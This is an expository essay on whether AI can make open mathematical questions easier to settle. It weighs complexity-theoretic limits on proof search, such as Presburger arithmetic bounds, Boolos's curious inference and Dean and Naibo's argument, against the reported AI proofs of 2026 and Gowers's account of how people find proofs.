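Two days after the VP ≠ VNP results, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far. Fortnow believes that such a proof needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, but he wrote this on 4 November, before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. In the same post, he admitted that he had failed to imagine that AI would find proofs for him in less than five years. His doubt therefore deserves less weight now than it did then.

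Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, lists three proven barriers that make the problem hard, each of which rules out a whole family of techniques. The oldest, by Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay, covers most arguments in the style of Gödel and Turing, which build a statement or program that contradicts whatever a supposed method answers. This fits with Gödel's remark that the only bound he could get by extending the proof of undecidability was φ(n) ≥ k·n. Maier's article is about a public project in which 117 AI agents had produced 457 machine-checked lemmas on P versus NP within about twenty hours. He sees no sign in those numbers that an answer is closer.

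### True statements whose proofs are too long for anyone

P = NP would help only with statements that have a reasonably short proof, and some true statements don't have one. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a method that a machine can use to decide every statement about whole numbers that uses only addition and logic, such as "every number is either x + x or x + x + 1 for some x".

The number of steps needed, however, can be enormous. In *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (1974), Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that there is a constant c > 0 such that every method of deciding statements in Presburger arithmetic needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of n symbols, for every large enough n. The same kind of bound holds for the length of proofs in any sound system, such as ZFC, that settles all these statements and whose axioms a machine can quickly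 recognise.

This is because a short statement about addition can refer to very large numbers. The formula y = x + x makes y twice x, and applying it twice makes y four times x. Applying that combined operation twice makes y 16 times x, and further rounds give 256 and then 65,536. After ten rounds, y is 2^1,024 times x, a factor with 309 digits.

It seems that each round should double the length of the formula, since it uses the previous formula twice. But one can write the previous formula once and say that it holds for both pairs of numbers:

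*There is a w such that, for all u and v, if (u, v) is (x, w) or (w, y), then v is [previous multiple] of u.*

So each round adds only a few dozen symbols. With a little more work, a short statement can describe a calculation whose number of steps is one of these huge numbers. An argument like the one for φ(n) then shows that no method can settle all such statements much faster.

The bound depends on the constant c, so the theorem alone doesn't give an exact length. Suppose, for illustration, that c were one hundredth and that 1,000 symbols were long enough for the bound to apply. Then some true statement of 1,000 symbols, less than a page, would have no proof shorter than 2^1,024 symbols, which is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

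This result applies to people as well as computers, because neither can write down a proof that is too long. It doesn't depend on any assumption about P and NP or about how brains work. But the theorem guarantees only that statements with such long proofs exist. The ones in Fischer and Rabin's proof describe long calculations, which nobody had asked about, and programs routinely decide the simpler statements about addition that come up when people check software. Rabin used the bound that year to argue against ambitious hopes for artificial intelligence, and the next section examines that argument.

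### How new axioms shorten old proofs

The length of a proof depends on the logical system. Gödel announced in a two-page note of 1936, *On the Length of Proofs*, that moving to a stronger logic, for instance from one about numbers to one that also covers sets of numbers, makes new theorems provable and shortens the proofs of infinitely many old ones by more than any computable amount. He measured length in lines and gave no proof. Buss published the first one in 1994.

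If one instead counts symbols and strengthens the system with a new axiom, a short argument follows from a 1971 result by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Let F be a consistent system with some arithmetic, and let A be a statement that F doesn't prove. The argument uses the statement "A or X", where X is any other statement.

1. If A is an axiom, "A or X" has a proof of a few lines, whatever X is.
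2. Without that axiom, F proves "A or X" exactly when F together with "not A" proves X.
3. F together with "not A" is consistent and includes arithmetic, so no method can decide in general what it proves.
4. Suppose that adding A never shortened a proof by more than some computable amount, say from 2^(2^m) symbols to m. Then step 1 would give a computable limit on the length of F's proofs of "A or X", and a machine could use that limit, as in the previous section, to decide whether F proves the statement. By steps 2 and 3, this is impossible.

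So for any computable function, however fast it grows, the new axiom shortens the proofs of some theorems of F by more than that function. These theorems are artificial, since there is little reason to prove "A or X" if one already accepts A, but they show that there is no general limit on how much an axiom can shorten proofs.

### Boolos's curious inference

George Boolos gave a much more concrete example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). The example has five premises about a function f and a property D. The numbers start from 1.

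- f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
- 1 has the property D.
- If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. This is obvious, because 1 has D, and whenever a number has D, so does the next, so every number has it. But the function grows very quickly. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2^x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

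The obvious argument isn't available in first-order logic, which allows statements about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. A first-order proof can go from 1 to 2 to 3, and tricks allow bigger steps, but Boolos proved that the number of symbols in any first-order proof from these premises is at least an exponential tower of 65,536 twos.

Second-order logic can also refer to all properties, and there the proof fits on a page:

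1. Call a number *reachable* if it has every property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. Clearly 1 is reachable, and if x is reachable, so is x + 1.
2. Call n *good* if f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x. The first two premises make 1 good, because f(1, x) starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time.
3. If n is good, so is n + 1. f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is reachable. If f(n + 1, x) is reachable, then so is f(n + 1, x + 1), because it equals f(n, f(n + 1, x)) and n is good.
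4. So every reachable number is good. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is reachable, and therefore it has the property D.

The definitions of "reachable" and "good" make the short proof possible. Without them, a faster machine would not help, because even a computer the size of the universe could not store the first-order proof, let alone find it. A person who kept to the five premises and first-order logic would be just as stuck, and a computer that works in second-order logic, set theory or Lean can state the short proof as easily as a person can.

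Whether a computer would think of the definitions is a separate question. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Christoph Benzmüller, David Fuenmayor, Alexander Steen and Geoff Sutcliffe gave variants of the problem to automated provers for higher-order logic. They had to supply only one abbreviation by hand, and the provers found the remaining lemmas. The provers were conventional search programs with no training on mathematical texts, so even this limited success was encouraging.

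### Finding a short proof that exists

Finding a short proof can be hard even when one exists and the proof system is fixed. This is true even of resolution, one of the simplest systems. To prove a statement by resolution, one writes its negation as a list of conditions and derives a contradiction. The only rule is that from "A or p" and "B or not p" one may conclude "A or B". For example, given the conditions "p or q", "not p or q" and "not q", the first two give q, which contradicts the third.

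Some simple facts have only very long resolution proofs. Counting shows that if 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, some hole has at least two pigeons. Resolution has no way to count, and in 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of its shortest proofs of this fact grows exponentially with the number of holes. Cook had shown in 1976 that if one may also introduce new letters as abbreviations for combinations of old ones, there are proofs whose length grows only as a power of the number of holes, so here too allowing definitions saves more than any faster machine could.

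In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that finding a resolution proof is NP-hard even when a short one exists. This holds even if the search may return a somewhat longer proof, say one whose length is the square or the tenth power of the shortest proof's length. A fast method for this search would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

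Their proof starts from a puzzle like those above and the question of whether it has a solution. They write a second list of conditions, which amounts to the claim "there is a short resolution proof that this puzzle has no solution", and ask how hard that claim is to refute.

- If the puzzle has a solution, the claim has a short refutation. Take the supposed proof and start from the contradiction at its end, which is false. Any false line must come from an earlier line that is also false under the puzzle's solution. Following these lines back leads to one of the puzzle's own conditions, but the solution makes all of those true.
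- If the puzzle has no solution, Atserias and Müller show that, for a suitable way of writing the claim, every refutation is exponentially long.

A program that always quickly found a refutation close to the shortest would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution, so no such program exists unless P = NP. This theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the disproof of that hypothesis in October doesn't affect it.

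The same goes for people who search for resolution proofs, but hardly anyone does. A mathematician would prove the pigeonhole principle by counting. Using a stronger system in this way can make proofs much shorter, but not necessarily easier to find. In 1998 Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed that if a program could always quickly find nearly shortest proofs in a system that allows abbreviations like Cook's, it could break the widely used encryption scheme RSA.

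## The argument that finding proofs is inherently hard

No program can decide every mathematical statement, and some short true statements have only extremely long proofs. Dean and Naibo use results like these to argue that AI will not make open mathematical questions much easier to settle. They wrote their paper in 2024, before AI had settled any famous question, so the events of 2026 tested their argument.

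The idea that finding proofs is inherently hard is older than the electronic computer. In a 2025 blog post, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, Dean and Naibo quote a 1921 lecture by the logician Heinrich Behmann. He compared a general method for proving theorems to the philosopher's stone, and thought it would turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Von Neumann wrote in 1927 that mathematics as people practised it "only makes sense because of this undecidability". These remarks don't address the possibility that machines could find most of the proofs mathematicians want even if no method decides every statement.

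### Lighthill and Rabin

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund artificial intelligence research, and it asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's opinion. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which he wrote after two months of reading and talking to researchers, he blamed many of the field's disappointments on the *combinatorial explosion*. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. Ten facts make 120 triples, and a thousand facts make about 166 million.

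According to Lighthill, the only programs that had worked on theorem proving and similar problems were heuristic ones, which store a large amount of knowledge from people's experience with the type of problem. He counted this as a setback for AI, because the intelligence in such programs came from people. British universities and funders lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

John McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is a device for reducing it. He was right, but neither he nor Lighthill could say how far heuristics would reduce it. Lighthill's remark about human knowledge was a better guide than he intended, since today's language models learn from a large part of what mathematicians have written and have found proofs despite the explosion.

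Lighthill had no theorem showing that the combinatorial explosion was unavoidable. Michael Rabin offered one in *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974), an address to a computing congress in Stockholm. He relied on the bound he had just proved with Fischer on statements about addition, which he thought raised the possibility that theorem-proving programs would inevitably behave badly. He suggested that even for rather short sentences, the shortest proof would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impractically long.

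The theorem guarantees only that such statements exist, not that they are common. Rabin seems to have recognized this limitation, since Dean and Naibo credit him with drawing attention to the question of how hard it is to prove the statements mathematicians care about.

### Dean and Naibo's version

Dean and Naibo begin by treating the settling of open questions as a single problem with infinitely many cases: given any statement, determine whether it follows from the accepted axioms. They do so because mathematicians keep asking new questions and their language can express infinitely many statements, so infinitely many will always be unsettled. Their argument has three premises.

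1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the rank of this task in the hierarchies of computability and complexity theory accurately measures how difficult the goal is.
2. For most of the formal systems that mathematicians would use, the task ranks as very hard.
3. If a task ranks as very hard, then no computer that people can build and use will make it easy to decide arbitrary cases of it.

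They conclude that AI will not make finding proofs, one of the central goals of mathematics, substantially easier. They expect it to stay hard for computers "for essentially the same reason it is difficult for humans".

The evidence for the second premise is very strong. For any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic, no method decides what has a proof. The task is also *complete*, so a method for it would solve every other problem whose "yes" answers a machine can confirm, including the halting problem of whether a given program will ever stop. Deciding what has a proof in weaker systems, such as arithmetic with only addition, is easier but still hard. Even for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", a fast method for recognising theorems would show that P = NP.

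The first objection Dean and Naibo answer is that mathematicians want to know what is true, which is not the same as what is provable from a fixed list of axioms. They reply that deciding truth is even harder than deciding provability, because a machine can list all the theorems of a formal system, but no machine can list exactly the true statements of arithmetic. Anyone who rejects their formal picture should therefore find their conclusion more plausible. This is a fair reply to someone who believes that people grasp truths beyond any formal system. But it compares one infinite set of statements with another, and we can infer little about how hard a particular statement is from how hard the whole set is.

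A second objection is that mathematicians look for ordinary proofs, which are shorter than formal ones and perhaps easier to find. Dean and Naibo reply that having the idea is usually much harder than writing it out formally, so the formal task still measures roughly the right thing. However, their measure, which comes from computability theory, does not account for length. In a blind search every extra symbol multiplies the work, so looking for an argument of 100 symbols is far easier than looking for its formal version of 400. Computability theory ranks the two searches equally because both eventually end if there is something to find. Dean and Naibo also treat it as an advantage that the theorems hold for almost any choice of axioms and proof system. But the choice can matter enormously in practice. In Boolos's example, an impossibly long proof became a page long in second-order logic.

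Their third reply is about parallel hardware, which runs many calculations at once. Suppose every processor could start another one at each step. After n steps there would be 2^n processors, enough to test every possible solution to a logical puzzle with n letters. Nobody can build such a machine, because processors take up room and in n steps a signal reaches only a region whose volume grows like n³. The chips that run neural networks multiply large arrays of numbers in parallel, but each chip has a fixed size, so adding chips only divides the running time by a fixed number. If a search takes 2^n steps, 10,000 processors can handle a value of n only 13 higher than one processor can in the same time.

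This reply is correct, and a later theorem makes the third premise stronger than Dean and Naibo needed. In 2002 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer published a theorem about a simple language for describing whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides all statements of up to 610 symbols in this language must have at least 10^125 components, so nobody could ever build one. The bound also applies to a circuit that stores a table of all the answers.

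### Worst cases and the questions people ask

Engineers nevertheless decide statements in Stockmeyer and Meyer's language every day. A program called MONA handles statements many thousands of symbols long, because the ones that come up in checking hardware and software are far easier than the hardest ones. This is a problem for the second half of the first premise, since we may learn very little about the statements people choose from a ranking that covers every statement of a language.

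Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves and take it more seriously than the others. They compare finding proofs to testing whether a number is prime. For a number of no special form, the simplest method is to try dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. But a Mersenne number, which is one less than a power of 2, has a much faster test. The test for 2^m − 1, where m is an odd prime, starts with 4. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps only the remainder on division by 2^m − 1. The Mersenne number is prime exactly if the result after m − 2 steps is 0. For 2^5 − 1 = 31, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime. For 2^11 − 1 = 2,047, the ninth step gives 1,736, so 2,047 is not prime. It equals 23 × 89.

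The difference is huge for larger numbers. In 1876 Édouard Lucas used an early form of this test to prove by hand that 2^127 − 1, which has 39 digits, is prime. The modern form takes 125 squarings, while trying every possible divisor would take about 10^19 divisions. Someone who knew only the general method would have thought the question was hopeless for any person, and for any computer of the next hundred years.

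Dean and Naibo note that a reasonably fast test now exists for all numbers, so logical puzzles make a better example. The general problem, SAT, is NP-complete, but it is easy if every condition joins only two letters. The condition "p or q" means that if p is false, q must be true, so choosing a value for one letter can force the values of others. A solver can pick a value for a letter and follow the consequences. If they don't contradict each other, the choice is safe to keep. If they do, the solver tries the other value, and if that also fails, the puzzle has no solution. With three letters in a condition, making one false doesn't force the value of either of the others, so this method no longer works.

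The questions mathematicians ask may similarly be easier than arbitrary statements, though Dean and Naibo add that they could also be harder. They call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements that mathematicians are likely to ask about or find important. They know of no systematic attempt to build one, and without it the first premise is an assumption. They seem to have become slightly more cautious about this premise, since they wrote in their paper that complexity theory "accurately" measures the difficulty of finding proofs, but in their later summary only that it approximates that difficulty.

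The summary also argues that finding proofs should differ from tasks that AI has mastered, such as board games, because a method for deciding provability would solve a whole class of other hard problems, and presumably a method for the other tasks would not. Chess is a counterexample. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who can win from a given position, on boards of unlimited size, is complete for exponential time, which means that any algorithm for it must take exponential time on some positions. Programs still beat the best human players, because they play on only 64 squares and don't need to play perfectly to beat people.

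In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), written after AI had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, one mathematician suggests measuring the difficulty of a single proof by the length of the shortest hint that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert can do without a 20-bit hint by trying all the million or so possibilities, but could not do this for a 200-bit hint. The idea is still informal, but unlike a complexity class, it takes into account what experts already know, which affects how difficult a real question is.

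*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) asks why people find long proofs at all, when the time for a blind search grows exponentially with a proof's length. Perhaps people find the proofs that are easy to find, or perhaps the statements that arise in practice have clever proofs. The paper answers that "surely both are true", and the next section looks at the clever methods. The first explanation is a reason for caution about the historical record, because it makes the questions people have settled a biased sample. It also makes famous open questions a good test of Dean and Naibo's argument, since they remained open after people had found the easier proofs.

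Another difficulty with the argument is that its premises apply to people too. People can't decide arbitrary statements either, yet they settle open questions every year. So the ranking is compatible with a great deal of success, and it gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead of machines. A logician made a similar point in a comment under the Dean and Naibo summary, agreeing that computational limits will keep AI from having godlike powers but seeing no reason why AI should not become much faster than people at finding proofs. The logician adds that a person searching for an idea is also doing "a type of brute force search", which AI could eventually match.

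### Brute force and existence statements

Dean and Naibo also examined three programs that had settled open questions between 1996 and 2024. One solved the Robbins problem in algebra, one answered a question about colouring whole numbers, and one used a language model to find large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. They concluded that all three programs had used brute force and that their results were essentially existence statements.

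They describe brute force as a search in which a program generates candidates and tests each one, and which might never stop if there were nothing to find. The search is general-purpose, so facts about the particular subject don't guide it, and it goes through far more cases than a person could look at.

The colouring result shows why the form of the statement matters. The statement is that, for some number n, every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to n red or blue gives three numbers of the same colour with a² + b² = c². Each n has finitely many colourings, so a computer can check it in finite time. If the statement is true, trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually confirm it. The actual proof needed a much cleverer program than one that tries every colouring, but one could see in advance that a search could succeed.

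Most famous open questions about numbers have a different form. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Checking the even numbers one by one will eventually turn up an exception if the conjecture is false, but will go on forever without confirming it if it is true.

The Riemann hypothesis is also a "for all numbers" statement, although this is far from obvious. In its usual form it is about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that is closely connected with the primes, and it states where that function equals zero. In 1939 Turing pointed out that one can restate it as a claim about whole numbers, and Georg Kreisel later reduced this to a claim that every whole number has a property that a computer can check. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published an especially simple version. Let σ be the sum of all the divisors of n, and let H be 1 +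 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n greater than 1,

σ < H + e^H × ln H.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, H is about 3.103, and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality barely holds. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a single n that violates the inequality would refute the hypothesis, but checking finitely many n can't prove it, so a proof has to deal with all n at once.

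Dean and Naibo knew that no computer had settled a significant "for all" question, and they thought this unsurprising, since brute force alone can't confirm one. But they also saw that "this statement has a proof" is always an existence statement, whatever form the statement itself takes, so a computer can confirm a "for all" statement by searching for a proof rather than for examples.

They thought this would not help much in practice. One of their reasons concerns proofs by induction, which show that 1 has some property and that if any number has it, so does the next. Often this works only for a stronger property than the one to be proved. For example, the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a square (1, 4, 9, 16). Knowing only that one of these sums is a square isn't enough to show that the next one is. But if the sum is exactly n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives (n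 + 1)², and the induction works. Someone has to think of the stronger property, and no general rule limits how complicated it may have to be.

Dean and Naibo wrote that programs were in principle no better off here than people, and did not yet have people's ways of finding the right property. The second claim reasonably described the software of 2024, but no theorem rules out a program acquiring those methods. Dean and Naibo concluded that an automated solution to a high-profile question "may still be a long way off", and that AI's influence on mathematics would remain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

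### The test in 2026

In their summary, Dean and Naibo accepted that people might come to regard the argument as obsolete if automation succeeded often enough on the questions that matter in practice. They also wrote that nothing in principle ruled out a system solving a high-profile open question, such as the Riemann hypothesis or the Navier–Stokes problem, essentially by brute force, and that the solution could be reported in "tomorrow's newspaper".

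According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof checked in Lean. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. These two proofs refute the prediction that such results were probably a long way off, but they don't show that most open questions are within reach. At least one of Dean and Naibo's other examples, P ≠ NP, was still open in early December.

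The AI agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof must have been extremely selective about what they tried. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that they worked largely autonomously for 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent, using computing power that probably cost millions of dollars. If each agent wrote 100 symbols a second, a rate assumed for illustration, together they would have written about 3 × 10^11 symbols. A blind search through all possible texts in a 100-symbol alphabet would have written that many symbols before it had tried every six-symbol text.

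This can still be called brute force if the term covers any guided cycle of attempts and tests. Dean and Naibo used it this broadly for the cap-set program, which ran about 2.5 million such cycles on a problem with more than 10^1,975 possible sets. They recognised that the program tried only a tiny fraction of these sets and asked why it succeeded. Much of what mathematicians do also fits this definition, so fitting it is no reason to expect machines to fail. On a narrower definition, in which the subject matter doesn't guide the search, the term describes the older programs much better than the new ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes the same distinction, and calls the computer proofs from before language models "more or less, brute-force searches by deterministic programs".

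The new proofs do have something in common with the old ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI systems tend to build long chains of reasoning from basic tools where people would cite a more advanced theorem, and that this difference is more likely to appear in complex proofs. This fits Dean and Naibo's observation that automated methods are general-purpose. Still, choosing which basic tools will lead to a distant goal takes some kind of mathematical judgement, which blind search lacks.

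The Navier–Stokes result also partly fits Dean and Naibo's claim about logical form. The equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's agents found one that develops a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. This is an existence result, but the flow is not a finite object like a colouring. A simulation can't distinguish a true singularity from a flow that is only becoming very fast, so the agents had to supply a proof. The Riemann hypothesis result doesn't fit the claim even partly, because the hypothesis is true and there was no exception to find. It is exactly the type of question that Dean and Naibo thought automated methods had not touched.

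A defender of the argument could reply that people contributed to these results. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. This matters for assigning credit, but it doesn't rescue Dean and Naibo's conclusion that applying AI would not make open questions substantially easier to settle, whether or not people were involved.

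Dean and Naibo do not seem to have responded to these results in print. A short version of the argument for the German Mathematical Society's journal, *On open questions, artificial intelligence, and mathematical difficulty* (2025), appeared a year before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Others have since restated the limits more narrowly. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI will replace mathematicians but accepts that it can bring previously inaccessible proofs within reach. He also accepts that Church and Turing ruled out only a procedure guaranteed to settle every problem. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) likewise explains that the limits apply to guarantees across all cases and don't make each individual case unsolvable.

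The second and third premises still hold in full, and so does the weaker conclusion that no machine will ever settle every question. Mathematicians will always be able to ask questions that neither they nor their machines can answer. As AI settles today's famous problems, the remaining and new ones may be as hard for future machines as the old ones were for people. But all of this would be true whether people do most of the proving or machines do nearly all of it.

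The argument fails when it moves from all statements to the questions mathematicians choose. Machines could settle some very famous ones, which complexity theory did not predict because its theorems were not about those questions. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) suggests a better way to frame the problem, treating proving as a search with a budget and a probability of success. One can then test how likely a given machine is to settle a given type of question for a given amount of money.

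## How people find proofs without trying everything

### Gowers's question

Mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs, even though no method settles every statement and, if P ≠ NP, no practical method finds every proof of limited length. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, a blog post of April 2022, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked what makes those proofs possible to find in a reasonable time. He also asked how people rule out so many possibilities when they seem to backtrack remarkably little.

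Gowers's broad answer was that mathematicians look at only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than the definition of a formal proof requires. He set this out in a manifesto, which the AI researcher Zhangir Azerbayev summarises in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022) as a distinction between two collections. The larger one contains every provable statement with each of its proofs, including statements nobody would ask about, such as "Either 2 + 2 = 4 or 91 is prime". The smaller one contains statements that mathematicians find interesting, with proofs that explain why they are true. Gowers wanted to know what distinguishes the smaller collection and why people can find proofs in it, and then to build a program that uses the answers.

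### What a guide and a few lemmas save

Suppose a proof has 20 steps, with 100 options at each step. Then there are 100^20 = 10^40 possible paths, and a machine that tested a billion billion every second would need about 300 trillion years to try them all.

Suppose a guide picks the right option half the time. The chance of getting all 20 steps right is 1 in 2^20, so finding the proof takes about a million attempts on average. With a guide that is right nine times in ten, it takes about eight.

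Finally, suppose the proof splits into four lemmas of five steps each, and one can check each lemma on its own. An attempt at one lemma succeeds on average once in 2^5 = 32 tries, so all four take about 128 attempts. Lemmas save so much because a mistake in step 18 no longer throws away steps 1 to 15.

| Search | Attempts |
|---|---|
| No guide, whole proof | up to 10^40 |
| No guide, four lemmas | up to 40 billion |
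| Guide right half the time, whole proof | about 1 million |
| Guide right half the time, four lemmas | about 128 |

The rows with lemmas assume that someone has already found the right lemmas, which can be the hardest part. Suppose only one in every 1,000 candidate sets of lemmas works, and rejecting a bad set takes as much effort as proving a good one. The total then rises from 128 attempts to 128,000. If a quick test on examples rules out 99 of every 100 bad sets, the total falls to about 1,400. So it is very useful to be able to tell that a lemma is false without trying to prove it.

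In *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), Ganesalingam and Gowers describe how people typically find a good intermediate statement. They guess one, see that it doesn't help, work out why, and use the reason to make a better guess, rather than guessing again with no new information.

Programs that rely on large searches run into the combinatorial explosion because each hard problem raises further ones. A program that considers 1,000 options at each of four levels faces a trillion combinations, while a person who considers three options at each level faces 81. CCIMI's *Human oriented automatic theorem proving*, a Cambridge project page, gives this as the reason to study human methods even on problems that a large search can already solve.

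### Questions within reach

Perhaps people succeed because they choose questions close to ones they can already answer. Much research starts from a known theorem and changes it a little, for instance by dropping a condition. Mathematicians who get stuck also switch to a related question. Someone who can't prove that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares might try to prove it only for primes. A proof for primes is enough, because the product of two sums of four squares is also a sum of four squares.

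Early in his career, Gowers spent a long time trying to prove a statement about Banach spaces, which can have infinitely many dimensions. A proof would have settled a famous open problem, but somebody later found a counterexample. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), he recalls that some ideas from the failed attempt were extremely useful for other problems. His papers show the problems he solved, which makes his search look more efficient than it was.

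Mathematicians succeed partly because they choose questions within reach, but they also settle questions that nobody chose for being easy. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed its proof in 1994 with ideas that Fermat could not have had. How mathematicians judge which questions are within reach also needs explaining.

### Definitions that shorten what follows

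*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that human mathematics is the part of formal mathematics that people can compress by building definitions, lemmas and theorems on top of one another. Its basic example is how we write numbers. Writing 4,096 as strokes takes 4,096 symbols, but with extra symbols for 10, 100 and 1,000 it takes only 4 + 0 + 9 + 6 = 19. With five extra symbols, for the powers of ten from 10 to 100,000, any number below a million takes at most 54 symbols.

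Most things don't compress like this. Consider strings of a million letters, each a or b, where order matters. Even with names for 1,000 chosen strings, writing out most million-letter strings still takes about 100,000 symbols or more. Naming a million strings lowers this only to about 50,000, because there are too few short texts to cover all the strings.

Mathlib behaves like numbers in ordinary notation, even though formal proofs, like the second case, are strings of symbols whose order matters. Aksenov and colleagues compared the written length of nearly 464,000 Mathlib entries from October 2025 with their length after replacing every name by what it stands for, down to the most basic terms. The typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens (words or symbols), however many layers of definitions and lemmas lay beneath, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each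 layer. The deepest entries had about 300 layers, and the longest entry expanded to about 10^104 terms.

The figure of 10^104 overstates how hard the mathematics is, because it counts a lemma's proof again every time something cites the lemma. If each of 300 lemmas cited the previous one twice, the last would expand to about 10^90 terms, even though a person would only have to write 300 short proofs. Pointless theorems that cited one another in the same way would grow just as fast. Compressibility may be necessary for people to find and remember mathematics, but it isn't enough to make a theorem interesting.

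Nobody yet has a good formula for how interesting a theorem is. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests several candidates and finds that counting how often other results use a theorem adds no information, though the same count helps for definitions.

Compression helps search by shortening the proof that has to be found. If a good definition cuts a proof from 20 steps to 5, the guide in the example above needs 32 attempts instead of a million. The short proof of Boolos's inference also depended on definitions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than people would have to keep to compressible paths. This is clearly true for blind search, because with 100 options per step, a billionfold speed-up allows only four or five more steps.

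AI systems do not seem to need proofs as tidy as Mathlib's. A proof can be shortened by proving each repeated piece only once. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much of this possible shortening had already been done in Mathlib and in 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. The figure was 31% for OpenAI's proofs and 73% for Mathlib's. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, it was 55% for OpenAI's and 86% for Mathlib's.

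Aryal also found that intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Those claims may still have been worth making. In the worked example, a lemma that lengthens the finished proof can save a lot of searching, because later mistakes can't undo it once it is proved.

Part of the gap probably comes from polish, since reviewers check contributions to Mathlib before accepting them. A cruder measure is how predictable the text is to a small language model trained on Mathlib. By that measure, human research code was much closer to OpenAI's code than to Mathlib's. Aryal's results are also not evidence that AI can do without compression. Almost all serious work in Lean, by people or machines, builds on Mathlib and its definitions, so the AI systems started from concepts that people had already found.

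### Judging what is likely to be true

To prove that P implies Q, a mathematician often looks for a statement R that follows from P and leads to Q. There may be several candidates, and a false one can never work. Gowers argues that choosing among them, and deciding when to give up on one, depends on judging what is probably true.

Here is a simple case. A set S of whole numbers, positive or negative, contains x − y whenever it contains x and y. Show that if S contains b, it also contains −b. In the 1970s the computer scientist Raymond Reiter built a program that tackled a more general version of this problem, which Ganesalingam and Gowers describe. Put in terms of whole numbers, it went as follows:

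1. The program worked backwards and looked for two members of S whose difference is −b.
2. The only member it knew was b, so it tried b and b. This would require 0 = −b.
3. It tested that equation on an example, found it false and went back.
4. It tried 0 and b, since 0 − b = −b. Now it had to show that S contains 0.
5. S does contain 0, because 0 = b − b.

The test in step 3 kept the program from trying to prove something false, but a person would probably not have made the wrong guess. The only known member of S is b, so the given rule can only be used to form b − b, which gives 0, and the rest is easy. Ganesalingam and Gowers conclude that if a fact looks essential and there is only one way to use it, one should use it, even without seeing how it will help. They also suggest assuming that a simple general statement is false unless it is obviously true.

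People make similar judgements about famous conjectures. When Gowers wrote in 2023, computers had confirmed Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, but he was more impressed by the success of a model that treats the primes as numbers picked at random with the right frequency, after allowing for small divisors. The model predicts how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes. For instance, even multiples of 3 should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. (96 has seven ways and 98 has three.) The predictions are very accurate for large numbers, and Gowers's reason for giving this more weight is that such precise predictions could easily have failed.

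He connects these judgements to proof with his "no-miracle principle", that a surprising statement will not be true unless it is true for a reason. The principle covers only natural statements, since one can always make up an artificial formula that fits the known cases and fails later. If he is right, thinking a statement "probably true" means thinking there is probably a reason for it that a search could find.

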